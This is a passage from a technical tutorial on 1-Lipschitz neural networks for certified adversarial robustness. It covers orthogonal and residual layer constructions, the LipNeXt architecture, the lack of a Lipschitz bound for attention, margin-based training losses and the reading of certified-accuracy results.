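Spectral normalisation is the simplest such map. It divides θ by its spectral norm, which programs usually estimate by power iteration. Because that estimate approaches the true norm from below, the normalised matrix can have a norm slightly above 1. Spectral normalisation can also leave the other singular values small. For example, it turns a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1 into one with entries 1 and 0.1, and five such layers shrink the second coordinate and its gradient by a factor of 100,000. *LipSSD* (2026),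 which describes a 1-Lipschitz object detector, gives this loss of gradient as the reason for using orthogonal convolutions instead.

Almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layers, or AOL, rescale each column separately. For a free matrix P, the weight matrix is W = PD, where D is diagonal with entries

Dᵢᵢ = 1 / √(Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ).

The entries of PᵀP are the inner products between the columns of P. If the columns are perpendicular, AOL divides each one by its length, so the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1 becomes the identity.

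Prach proves that the spectral norm of W never exceeds 1 by showing that PDv is never longer than v. For a vector v, set w = Dv. The squared length of PDv is the sum over all i and j of (PᵀP)ᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ. Since 2wᵢwⱼ is at most wᵢ² + wⱼ², this sum is at most Σᵢ wᵢ² Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ. By the choice of D, that equals Σᵢ vᵢ², the squared length of v (a column of zeros contributes nothing).

AOL needs no iteration, but it shortens some inputs when the columns are not orthogonal. For columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the singular values after rescaling are 1 and 0.41. Prach and Lampert (2022) report in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* that the learned matrices end up close to orthogonal, so training removes much of this shortening. Anyone implementing AOL should check that the formula includes the square root, because the version Hu and colleagues print omits it. Without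 the root, a column of length 0.1 would be rescaled to length 10.

Other maps produce orthogonal matrices exactly. Two of them start from a skew-symmetric matrix A, one whose transpose is −A, which a program can obtain from any square θ as θ − θᵀ. The Cayley transform is

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Transposing A swaps I − A with I + A, and the two matrices commute, so everything in the product QᵀQ cancels and leaves I. For A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], written row by row,

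I − A = [[1, −1], [1, 1]] and (I + A)⁻¹ = ½ · [[1, −1], [1, 1]].

Their product, Q = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], is an anticlockwise rotation by 90 degrees, which sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). If the entries of A are t and −t instead of 1 and −1, the angle is twice the arctangent of t, so a 2-by-2 Cayley matrix can produce any rotation except 180 degrees. Some papers, including Hu and colleagues', swap the signs, which reverses the rotation but does not affect the guarantee.

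The matrix exponential of A,

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …,

is also orthogonal, because its transpose exp(−A) is its inverse. For the same 2-by-2 matrix it gives a rotation by one radian, about 57 degrees. Skew orthogonal convolutions, or SOC, use this map with a truncated series. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, give the usual lengths as 5 terms in training and 12 at inference.

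The block reflector, or BRO, computes

I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

The third map is a reflection that reverses the part of a vector in the column space of θ and leaves the rest unchanged. If θ has the single column (1, 0), the map turns (3, 2) into (−3, 2). θ needs fewer columns than rows, since a square invertible θ would always give −I. The matrix to invert has only as many rows as θ has columns, so it can be much smaller than the one in the Cayley transform. A fourth map, LOT, uses ten rounds of Newton's method to compute θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2), the orthogonal matrix nearest to θ.

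### Residual layers

Many modern networks use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer f is 1-Lipschitz, x + f(x) can have a Lipschitz constant as large as 2. Averaging x and f(x) keeps the constant at most 1, but the two terms can cancel. If f(x) = −x, for example, the output is zero for every input.

The convex potential layer, or CPL, avoids the factor of 2 by subtracting a term of a particular form:

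y = x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

In any region where the same neurons are active, the derivative of the layer is I − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀSW, where S is diagonal with 1 for active neurons and 0 for the others. The eigenvalues of WᵀSW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the derivative lie between −1 and 1, and the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs. For a scalar input x with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|.

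CPL divides every neuron's contribution by the same number, ‖W‖². If two neurons have perpendicular weights of lengths 10 and 1, CPL divides both contributions by 100, and the second neuron has almost no effect. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) introduced SLL, which gives each neuron its own divisor, computed much as in AOL but with extra learnable weights. In the same example, SLL's divisors can be 100 and 1. SLL also needs no power iteration. Like CPL and SLL, sandwich layers contain their own activation, but they place it between two blocks taken from one orthogonal matrix.

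### An optimiser that keeps the weights orthogonal

The remaining approach stores the orthogonal matrix X itself and changes the way the optimiser updates it. An ordinary step subtracts a multiple of the gradient G, and the result is generally not orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe a two-stage replacement. The optimiser computes the skew-symmetric matrix

A = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX)

and then sets X to X · exp(−ηA), where η is the step size. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the constraint holds after every step. For example, if X is the identity, G = [[0.3, 0.2], [−0.4, 0.1]] and η = 0.1, then A = [[0, 0.3], [−0.3, 0]] and the update is a rotation by 0.03 radians. The optimiser ignores the rest of G, which would only stretch or shrink X.

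Computing matrix exponentials exactly would be slow, but large networks are trained with small steps, so Hu and colleagues truncate the series. They keep terms up to the square when the Frobenius norm of the exponent is below 0.05, up to the cube when it is below 0.25, and up to the fourth power when it is below 1. They combine this with Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each entry of the update by a measure of its recent size. For a skew-symmetric update, the matrix of these sizes is symmetric, so the division keeps the update skew-symmetric. But the paper's pseudocode omits the multiplication by Xᵀ, without which the exponent is generally not skew-symmetric, so implementers should follow the equation instead.

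Shortening the series makes the matrices drift slightly from orthogonality. Stopping at the squared term multiplies lengths by at most 1 + t⁴/8, where t is the largest singular value of the exponent. Below the threshold of 0.05, t is at most 0.035, so the excess is at most two parts in ten million per step. After 1,000 steps, it is at most 0.02% per matrix, or about 2% for a network that multiplies by 96 such matrices. The longer truncations shrink lengths slightly, so they do not break the bound. Hu and colleagues correct the drift after each pass through the training data by replacing every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. A certificate should use the weights immediately after such a correction.

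Hu and colleagues also use Lookahead, which periodically moves the weights halfway back to an earlier point. To keep the matrices orthogonal, they add up the recent exponents, halve the sum and apply its exponential to the earlier matrix. For small steps, this gives approximately the midpoint. Averaging two orthogonal matrices directly would break the constraint. For instance, the average of the identity and a 90-degree rotation multiplies every vector's length by 0.707.

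### Why convolutions are harder

All these constructions start from a matrix of manageable size. A convolution is also a linear map, but its full matrix has a row and a column for every number in the image. For a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels (values per position), that is 65,536 rows and columns, or 4.3 billion entries. The filter, or kernel, has far fewer weights, but constraining them alone is not enough because the filter's positions overlap.

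A convolution can have a Lipschitz constant above 1 even when its kernel has Euclidean norm 1. For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8), applied to one-dimensional signals, multiplies a constant signal by 1.4 and the amplitude of a signal alternating between 1 and −1 by 0.2. The Lipschitz constant of this convolution is therefore 1.4.

The Fourier transform simplifies the problem by writing a signal as a sum of waves. A convolution only rescales and shifts each wave, provided that the signal wraps around at its edges (circular padding). For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) multiplies the size of each wave by a factor between 0.2 and 1.4. With c channels, each frequency has its own c-by-c matrix of complex numbers, and the convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when none of these matrices has a spectral norm above 1. A designer can therefore apply the Cayley transform, LOT or BRO to each small matrix.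 Converting the result back to an ordinary convolution would generally produce a kernel as large as the image. To avoid this, programs transform the input of every layer, multiply it by the matrix at each frequency and transform it back, even at inference.

Other methods work on the kernel directly. The convolutional version of AOL computes its divisors from the overlaps between shifted copies of the kernel. For (0.6, 0.8), the overlaps add up to 1 + 0.48 + 0.48 = 1.96, so AOL divides by √1.96 = 1.4, which is exactly the right amount. Prach proves the bound for any common type of padding. BCOP uses the Björck–Bowie iteration to produce 2k − 1 small orthogonal matrices, then builds an orthogonal k-by-k kernel from them.

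SOC applies the exponential series to the input one convolution at a time. Brau and colleagues write that this prevents a program from storing the finished kernel, but *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, computes the exponential of the kernel once per weight update and stores it. The stored kernel is larger than the original, which limits the speedup in practice, but training needs to keep only one intermediate result per layer instead of one per term of the series.

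### Activations that preserve gradients

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, so it preserves the bound, but it blocks the gradient at every inactive neuron. If half the neurons are inactive and the gradient is spread evenly across neurons, its norm shrinks by a factor of √2 at each layer, leaving about 3% after ten layers. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights, but in a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers, no layer can amplify the gradient. The margin then grows with distance from the decision boundary at only 3% of the rate the certificate allows for, so the certified radius is far smaller than the true distance to the boundary.

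GroupSort avoids this by sorting the numbers within small groups. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin or MinMax, and it turns both (1, 3) and (3, 1) into (3, 1). Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the gradient keeps its full length, but the function is nonlinear because the order depends on the input. Most 1-Lipschitz networks use this activation. The objection to ReLU doesn't apply to the residual layers, since a single CPL neuron already computes an absolute value, with slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. In preliminary experiments, Prach and colleagues still got better results by adding MaxMin between CPL or SLL layers.

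Hu and colleagues use an even simpler activation, β-Abs. It takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged, so every slope is 1 or −1. With β = 0.5, it is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation. For example, rotating the pair (1, 3) by 45° gives its difference and sum, each divided by √2, which are −1.41 and 2.83. Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives (3, 1), the same output as MaxMin. The surrounding orthogonal matrices can learn this rotation, so networks with either activation can represent the same functions. Hu and colleagues set β to 0.75 by default, which raised certified accuracy in their tests by about half a percentage point over MaxMin.

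Gains from new activations have generally been small. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) presents an activation that avoids a theoretical limitation of MaxMin, but Prach, one of its two authors, later wrote that the improvement barely carried over to actual classifiers.

An error in a layer's constant does more damage, because the constants multiply across layers. Boissin and colleagues found that the original implementation of another activation, Householder, omitted a factor of 1/√2, so its constant was √2 instead of 1. Ten such layers would raise the network's product bound from 1 to 32.

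Normalisation layers also need a known bound. Batch normalisation divides by a measured standard deviation, so it can amplify differences by any amount when that deviation is small. Boissin and colleagues' library offers layers that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Inside a LipNeXt block

Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt combines these ideas without convolution. Their optimiser works only on square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. The network must therefore pass information between neighbouring image positions in another way.

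A block receives an array X with C channels at each position and computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

1. It adds p, a learned number for each position. Adding the same number to two inputs does not change the distance between them.
2. It multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. The shift S moves one sixteenth of the channels one position up, another sixteenth down, and as many to the left and to the right. The other three quarters stay in place. Channels that leave the image on one side re-enter on the opposite side, so S only rearranges numbers and preserves length.
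4. It multiplies by Rᵀ, which undoes the rotation, and then by a second orthogonal matrix M.
5. It adds a bias b and applies the activation σ, which is β-Abs.

Without the shift, Rᵀ would cancel R and each position would remain isolated. In Hu and colleagues' tests, removing the shift reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels reduced it to 79.0%, possibly because the network then loses information about where features were. The learned R lets each block shift different combinations of channels.

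After the last block, the network pools each channel into one number, the Euclidean length of its values over all positions. Changing a vector changes its length by at most the length of the change, so this step is also 1-Lipschitz. With 4,096 channels, each block has two matrices of 16.8 million entries, so a version with 32 blocks has about 1.07 billion parameters.

Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem. A single-channel convolution with circular padding, it states, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. Their proof assumes that an inequality is an equality, and the theorem is false for kernels as large as the image. For example, the 2-by-2 kernel with rows (½, ½) and (½, −½) preserves all distances on a 2-by-2 image.

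The conclusion still holds for the small kernels used in practice. In one dimension, a convolution preserves lengths only if its kernel has zero inner product with every shifted copy of itself. A kernel with more than one non-zero entry fails this condition, because shifting it until only its first and last non-zero entries overlap gives a non-zero inner product. This argument requires an image at least 2k − 1 positions wide for a kernel of width k, so that the copies do not also overlap around the edge. The theorem covers convolutions that treat each channel separately, but convolutions that mix channels, such as BCOP's, can preserve lengths with larger kernels.

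### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, rely on attention. Its input is a list of vectors called tokens. For each token, attention computes a score against every token, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens, after multiplying by learned matrices. In standard dot-product attention, the score is an inner product.

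A small example shows why this has no global Lipschitz constant. Let the tokens be the numbers −a, 0 and a, and set all learned matrices to 1. The middle token has a score of 0 with each token, so its output is the plain average, 0. If it moves to a tiny value δ, its scores with the outer tokens become −aδ and aδ, the weights tilt towards a, and the output becomes approximately

δ · (2a² + 1)/3.

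The output moves 67 times as far as the input if a = 10, and 6,667 times as far if a = 100. No finite constant covers every a. This happens because a change in the input alters the weights in proportion to a, and the weights then multiply tokens of size a. The softmax alone does not cause the problem, since its own constant is only one half (*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, 2025).

Restricting the inputs to a ball gives a finite bound, though *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that it grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction is mild because real inputs are bounded. A finite bound may be enough for that paper's theoretical purposes, but certification needs a small one. For example, six layers with a constant of 67 each have a product bound of about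 90 billion.

In 2021, Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which scores each pair of tokens by minus the squared distance between them, so distant tokens get almost no weight. In the three-token example, the output of the middle token moves 1.42 times as far as the input if a = 1 and almost exactly as far if a = 10. Luo and colleagues report that the bound for L2 attention no longer depends on the size of the inputs but still depends on the length of the sequence. Each layer therefore has a finite bound, but not one fixed at 1.

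LipsFormer (2023) extends the approach to the whole transformer. It replaces inner products with a scaled cosine similarity and limits the weights on the residual branches. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides by each token's standard deviation, with a step that only centres the values. The resulting bound is finite, but the goal is stable training, which doesn't require a bound near 1. If each of 12 blocks had a constant of 3, the product bound would be about 531,000, nearly as large as AlexNet's and also too large for useful certificates.

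*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer that is 1-Lipschitz only when one token changes and the collection of tokens it attends to stays fixed. For changes in that collection, the paper gives only an unspecified constant that depends on the input region and the depth. An attacker who alters an image changes both at once, so a certificate would also need this second constant. Brau and colleagues concluded in their 2026 tutorial that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt uses no attention. It adapts its overall layout from LiResNet and mixes image positions with simple shifts, an idea inspired by research on transformer-style networks.

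### Memory, speed and the choice of a layer

Early papers make these layers hard to compare. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced CPL, compares it with SOC and Cayley networks of different architectures. In 2024 Prach and colleagues put seven layer types into the same convolutional architecture, with the same loss and optimiser, and gave each 2, 10 or 24 hours of training on one A100 graphics processor. Because they limited the time instead of the number of epochs, slow layers got fewer passes through the data.

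They also counted the operations needed to compute the constrained weights. The last column of the table below gives only the leading terms of each count. In the table, s is the image width, c the number of channels, k the kernel width and t the number of iterations.

| Layer | Work on each input | Training memory for each input (convolution = 1) | Work on the weights at each training step |
|---|---|---|---|
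| AOL | 1 convolution | 1 | c³k⁴ |
| BCOP | 1 convolution | 1 | c³kt + c³k³ |
| CPL | 2 convolutions | 3 | s²c²k² |
| SLL | 2 convolutions | 3 | c³k⁴ |
| SOC | 5 convolutions in training, 12 at inference | 5 | c²k²t |
| Cayley | Fourier transforms and small matrix products | 2.5 | s²c³ |
| LOT | Fourier transforms and small matrix products | 3 | 4s²c³t |

The Fourier methods need more memory as images grow, because they use a separate matrix for each frequency. For a 32-by-32 image, 64 channels and a 3-by-3 kernel, the plain kernel has 36,864 numbers. During training, a Cayley layer stores about 6.3 million numbers for its weight transformation, and LOT with ten iterations stores about 168 million. At a resolution of 224 by 224, both methods store 49 times as many. AOL stores only five times as many numbers as the kernel has, at any resolution.

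After training, a program can compute the constrained weights once and store them, so an AOL or BCOP layer takes the same amount of computation as an ordinary convolution. CPL and SLL still need two convolutions, and Cayley and LOT still need their Fourier transforms. SOC in its original form takes the most computation because it repeats the convolution for every term of the series.

Newer software has reduced some of this overhead. Boissin and colleagues extended BCOP to kernels that skip positions or treat groups of channels separately, as many modern networks require. They tested their own library and report that training on ImageNet with a batch size of 256 took at most 1.13 times as long as with ordinary convolutions.

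Hu and colleagues compared training times for whole networks on ImageNet, using a machine with eight H100 processors. BRONet is a convolutional network built from block reflectors.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

The smaller LipNeXt thus trains slightly faster than BRONet, even though it has about twelve times as many parameters. Much of the difference comes from number formats. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, whereas LiResNet occasionally overflowed in that format and had to use 32 bits. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which take up more memory and gain little from processors built for low precision. The comparison is therefore between complete systems on particular hardware and does not isolate the effect of the layers.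 Hu and colleagues report no inference times. After training, the savings from their optimiser no longer matter, but every prediction still uses a billion parameters.

AOL and BCOP are good candidates for a small network that must respond quickly, because after training they need no more computation than an ordinary convolution. CPL and SLL need twice as much but provide a residual connection, and the Fourier methods are best suited to small images. LipNeXt is a good choice when computing resources allow a very large model. Size alone does not explain its results, though, because an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters had lower certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, than a LipNeXt with 64 million.

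## Training for wide margins

The certified radius m/(√2 · L) depends on the margin m as well as the Lipschitz bound L. Training has to make the margin large, and the usual training loss does not reliably do this. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins may be "certifiable but useless", because its certificates are correct but the radii are close to zero.

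### Why ordinary cross-entropy is not enough

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. Let gᵢ be the gap between the correct class's score and the score of rival i. The loss is then

log(1 + Σ exp(−gᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all rivals. Its gradient with respect to the scores is the list of softmax probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class, as *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) derives. Each training step therefore lowers every rival's score in proportion to its probability and raises the correct score by the sum of those amounts.

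An unconstrained network can always reduce this loss on correctly classified images by scaling up its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't, because its scores can differ only by a limited amount between images. Béthune and colleagues point out that such a network cannot reach zero loss with two classes. The radii can then be small in two ways, depending on the scale of the scores.

If the gaps are well below 1, the probabilities are nearly equal. With ten classes, every rival has a probability of about 0.1, however far it is behind the correct class. The loss then depends on the average gap rather than the smallest one, which determines the certified radius. Suppose a training step on a picture of a cat widens the gaps over eight easy rivals by 0.1 each but narrows the gap over "dog", the closest rival, by 0.5. The loss changes by about −0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.03, so it falls even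 though the margin has shrunk by 0.5.

If the gaps between scores are well above 1, the loss gradient fades too early. With two classes, it drops to 2% of its maximum once the correct class leads by 3.9. For L = 1, that lead would certify a radius of 2.75, which is larger than is achievable for most images. For L = 128, it certifies a radius of only 0.02, and the remaining gradient does little to increase it. Multiplying a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by 128 before computing the loss has the same effect.

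### Temperature and offset

The standard remedy adds two settings, a temperature t and an offset m:

t · log(1 + Σ exp((m − gᵢ)/t)).

According to Brau and colleagues, Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced the offset m, and Prach and Lampert added the temperature t. The program subtracts m from the correct class's score only during training, so that class has to lead by more than m before the loss becomes small. A typical choice is m = √2 · L · ε, where ε is the target radius. Multiplying the loss by t keeps the gradient from growing as t shrinks. Without this factor, the gradient's length can reach √2/t, the bound given in *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023).

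Suppose the earlier cat image, which scores 0.70 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", also scores 0.10 for a third class, "truck". The 1-Lipschitz network already classifies the image correctly, with a certified radius of 0.283.

| t | m | Probability of "cat" | Loss | Gradient for "cat" | Gradient for "dog" | Gradient for "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.451 | 0.797 | −0.549 | 0.302 | 0.247 |
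| 0.1 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.002 | −0.020 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.468 | 0.076 | −0.532 | 0.468 | 0.063 |

A training step moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient. Without an offset, the upward push on "cat" is 27 times as strong at t = 1 as at t = 0.1, so training at the higher temperature keeps widening the margin after the network's answer is correct. But 45% of the downward push at t = 1 falls on "truck", which does not limit the radius. With an offset of 0.4, the push at t = 0.1 is almost as strong as at t = 1, and 88% of the downward push falls on "dog".

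### Where each loss directs its push

As t approaches zero, the formula above turns into the hinge loss,

max(0, √2 · L · ε − g),

where g is the smallest gap, which is negative for a misclassified image. The hinge loss pushes equally hard on every image that falls short of the target radius, including hopeless ones, and ignores all the others. It also acts only on the strongest rival.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, the 2021 paper behind the GloRo method, turns certification itself into a class. The program adds an "abstain" score to the list:

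z⊥ = maxᵢ (zᵢ + ε · Kᵢ).

Here zᵢ is the score of class i, the maximum runs over all classes except the predicted one, and Kᵢ is a Lipschitz bound for the difference between the predicted class's score and zᵢ. If the predicted class still has the highest score, the prediction is certified at radius ε. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to the extended list. GloRo networks do not have a fixed Lipschitz constant, so the gradient also passes through Kᵢ, and training reduces the Lipschitz bound while widening the margin.

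Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, found a weakness in this design. The abstain score depends only on the closest competing class, so a training step adds the required margin against that class alone, and another class may then become the closest. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the closest competing class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images during the first 100 epochs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it changed for about 10%.

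Their replacement, EMMA (short for Efficient Margin Maximization), gives every rival its own margin. The loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(eᵢ · Kᵢ − gᵢ)),

where Kᵢ now bounds the difference between the correct score and rival i's. The radius eᵢ is the one the network currently achieves against that rival, gᵢ/Kᵢ, but never less than 0 or more than ε. This leads to three cases:

- If the rival is ahead, eᵢ is 0 and the rival's term is the one in ordinary cross-entropy.
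- If the correct class is ahead by less than the target requires, eᵢ · Kᵢ equals gᵢ, so the rival enters the loss exactly level with the correct class. All rivals in this position receive the same push, whichever of them is currently closest.
- If the network has reached the target radius against the rival, the added margin stays at ε · Kᵢ and the push fades as the gap grows.

The program has to treat eᵢ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise eᵢ · Kᵢ − gᵢ would be zero for any scores, and the rivals in the middle case would drop out of the loss. The original formula applies the EMMA offset to all rivals, although Brau and colleagues describe it as depending on the runner-up.

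The next table compares the losses for a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes, a temperature of 0.1 and a target radius of 36/255, which requires a gap of 0.2. Each entry shows how strongly the loss pushes the correct score up, scaled so that cross-entropy's maximum is 1.

| Loss | Wrong by 0.3 | Right by 0.1 (radius 0.07) | Right by 0.4 (radius 0.28) | Right by 0.8 (radius 0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
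| Cross-entropy, no offset | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| Cross-entropy, offset 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.12 | below 0.01 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GloRo | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.13 | below 0.01 |
| EMMA | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.12 | below 0.01 |

The losses differ most on images that the network classifies correctly but cannot yet certify. Ordinary cross-entropy puts little weight on these images. GloRo pushes less on misclassified images than the other losses do. With two classes, the abstain score for a misclassified image is the correct class's score plus a margin, so lowering the abstain score also lowers the correct class's score, which cancels part of the push. EMMA prioritizes misclassified images and pushes less on uncertified ones than a fixed offset does.

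At higher temperatures, much of the push goes to images that don't need it. With t = 1 and an offset of 0.2, an image classified correctly by a margin of 0.8 still receives a push of 0.35, compared with 0.62 for one misclassified by 0.3. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet and a logit-annealing loss that addresses this problem. Brau and colleagues explain that the loss reduces the push on images whose margin comfortably exceeds the target, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the rest.

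Measured gains from changing the loss are modest. Hu, Zou and colleagues compared EMMA with an earlier GloRo loss that weighs accuracy against robustness, using the same LiResNet architecture. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it rose from 28.8% to either 30.0% or 30.3% (two tables in the paper disagree). This larger gain fits their explanation. But clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet, so part of EMMA's gain may have come from trading clean accuracy for certified accuracy. A different setting of the older loss might have made the same trade.

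### Temperature and the Lipschitz constant as one control

The scores enter the loss only after being divided by the temperature, so training a 1-Lipschitz network at temperature t is equivalent to training a network with L = 1/t at temperature 1, provided the offset is also divided by t. In the two-class case without an offset, the loss's push toward a wider margin falls to 2% of its maximum at a certified radius of 2.75 · t/L. Either doubling the temperature or halving L doubles that radius.

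Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores by their temperature, while some other papers divide by it, so a larger temperature acts like a larger L. They attribute part of the poor accuracy that others had reported for 1-Lipschitz networks to the default temperature of 1. After tuning the temperature, they reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network.

Rescaling during training leads to a different network, although rescaling a finished network does not change its radii. *LiST* measured the effect by training the same 18-layer residual architecture on CIFAR-10 with different values of L. The table below also gives the calibration error, which is the average difference between the network's confidence and its accuracy. The attack column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, at a radius of 0.5. This is larger than the radius used in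 the certified column, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | 23.0% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 13.5% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 3.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | 1.6% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | 5.5% |
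| LiST, no offset | 86.6% | 34.5% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% | 53.0% | 1.2% |

The network with L = 128 has the highest clean accuracy of the group, but almost none of its predictions can be certified at 36/255. It still classified about a third of the images correctly under the attack at the larger radius, so the certificate probably understates its stability considerably. The network with L = 1 underfits and is worse than the network with L = 4 on every measure in the table, so L = 1 is a poor setting here at temperature 1.

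The confidence errors point in opposite directions. With L = 1, the network is right 23 percentage points more often than its stated confidence suggests, while with L = 128 it is overconfident by 5.5 points. The LiST method uses this as a signal for adjusting L during training:

1. Train for one epoch on 90% of the training data.
2. On the remaining 10%, find the temperature T that best matches the scores to the correct labels. If T is above 1, the network is overconfident.
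3. Divide L by T and repeat until L varies by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs.
4. Fix L and train for another 100 epochs on all the data.

On CIFAR-10, the search ended with L at about 35, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 gave final values within 3% of one another. The search took roughly 2,200 epochs, or about 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The final L varied with the dataset and the size of the training set. It was 25 on CIFAR-100, 15 on Tiny-ImageNet, and only 5.2 on CIFAR-10 when the training set had 1,000 images instead of 50,000.

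The method removes the search over L, but a well-calibrated network can still have low certified accuracy. Without an offset, LiST's certified accuracy was 34.5%, compared with 62.1% for the L = 4 network. The paper does not explain why another of its tables gives 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting. With an offset of 3, LiST came within about a point of the L = 4 network on clean, certified and attacked accuracy, and its calibration was much better. However, the paper deliberately did not apply temperature scaling to the comparison networks. Applying it to the trained L = 4 network could improve calibration without changing any certified radius, so the experiments do not establish that LiST is better than this simpler procedure.

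### Choosing the training radius

The target radius in the loss can differ from the test radius. Hu, Zou and colleagues start the target at 0.1 times the test radius, increase it steadily to twice the test radius over the first half of training, and keep it there. For LipNeXt on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues also use EMMA but set the maximum to 1.5 times the test radius. Neither paper derives its factor from theory. A plausible reason for exceeding the test radius is that margins are usually smaller on new images than on training images.

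A small initial radius lets the network learn to classify before it has to widen its margins. EMMA has a similar effect on each image, since the added margin is zero until the network classifies that image correctly. When Hu, Zou and colleagues replaced this adaptive margin with a fixed one, their networks underfitted unless they weakened the data augmentation or reduced the training radius. Those changes could cause overfitting, and the overall results were worse than with EMMA.

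Training for a larger radius lowers clean accuracy even with a good schedule. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for the two common ImageNet radii, and the version with two billion parameters had a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for 1.0.

A reasonable starting offset for a new network is √2 · L · ε, with ε between 1 and 2 times the required radius. An offset copied from another paper can be badly wrong if L differs. For example, an offset of 3 corresponds to a radius of 2.12 if L = 1 but only 0.06 if L = 35. The temperature then needs a search over several powers of two, because the useful range varies so much between tasks.

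A model with high clean accuracy but tiny certified radii, like the one with L = 128 above, needs a higher temperature or a larger offset. Low accuracy on the training images is a sign of underfitting, which calls for a lower temperature or a smaller offset. If clean and certified accuracy both rise when the temperature falls, as they did between L = 1 and L = 4, the earlier setting was too strict. High training accuracy with much lower test accuracy is a sign of overfitting, which more data can reduce. Low confidence alone is not a fault, since L = 4 was underconfident by 13 points yet had the highest certified accuracy of the fixed settings in the table.

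Stopping training when the validation loss is lowest can end it too early. *LiST* reports that this loss often levels off or rises slightly while the network is still becoming more robust. Certified accuracy on held-out images, at the required radius, measures robustness more directly.

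## Measuring clean and certified accuracy

Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report each model's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at one or more radii. Results for two models are comparable only if they use the same norm, radius, input scale and test set. Even then, a difference between them may come from extra training data, a larger model or another team's training run.

### Reading a results table

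Tables for CIFAR-10 typically report certified accuracy at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The figures in a row normally come from one network, so the drops between columns show how its certified radii are distributed. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters has a clean accuracy of 81.5% and certified accuracies of 71.2%, 59.2% and 45.9% at these radii. It therefore classifies 10.3% of the test images correctly but with a certified radius below 36/255. Another 12.0% have a radius between 36/255 and 72/255, and 13.3% have one between 72/255 and 108/255.

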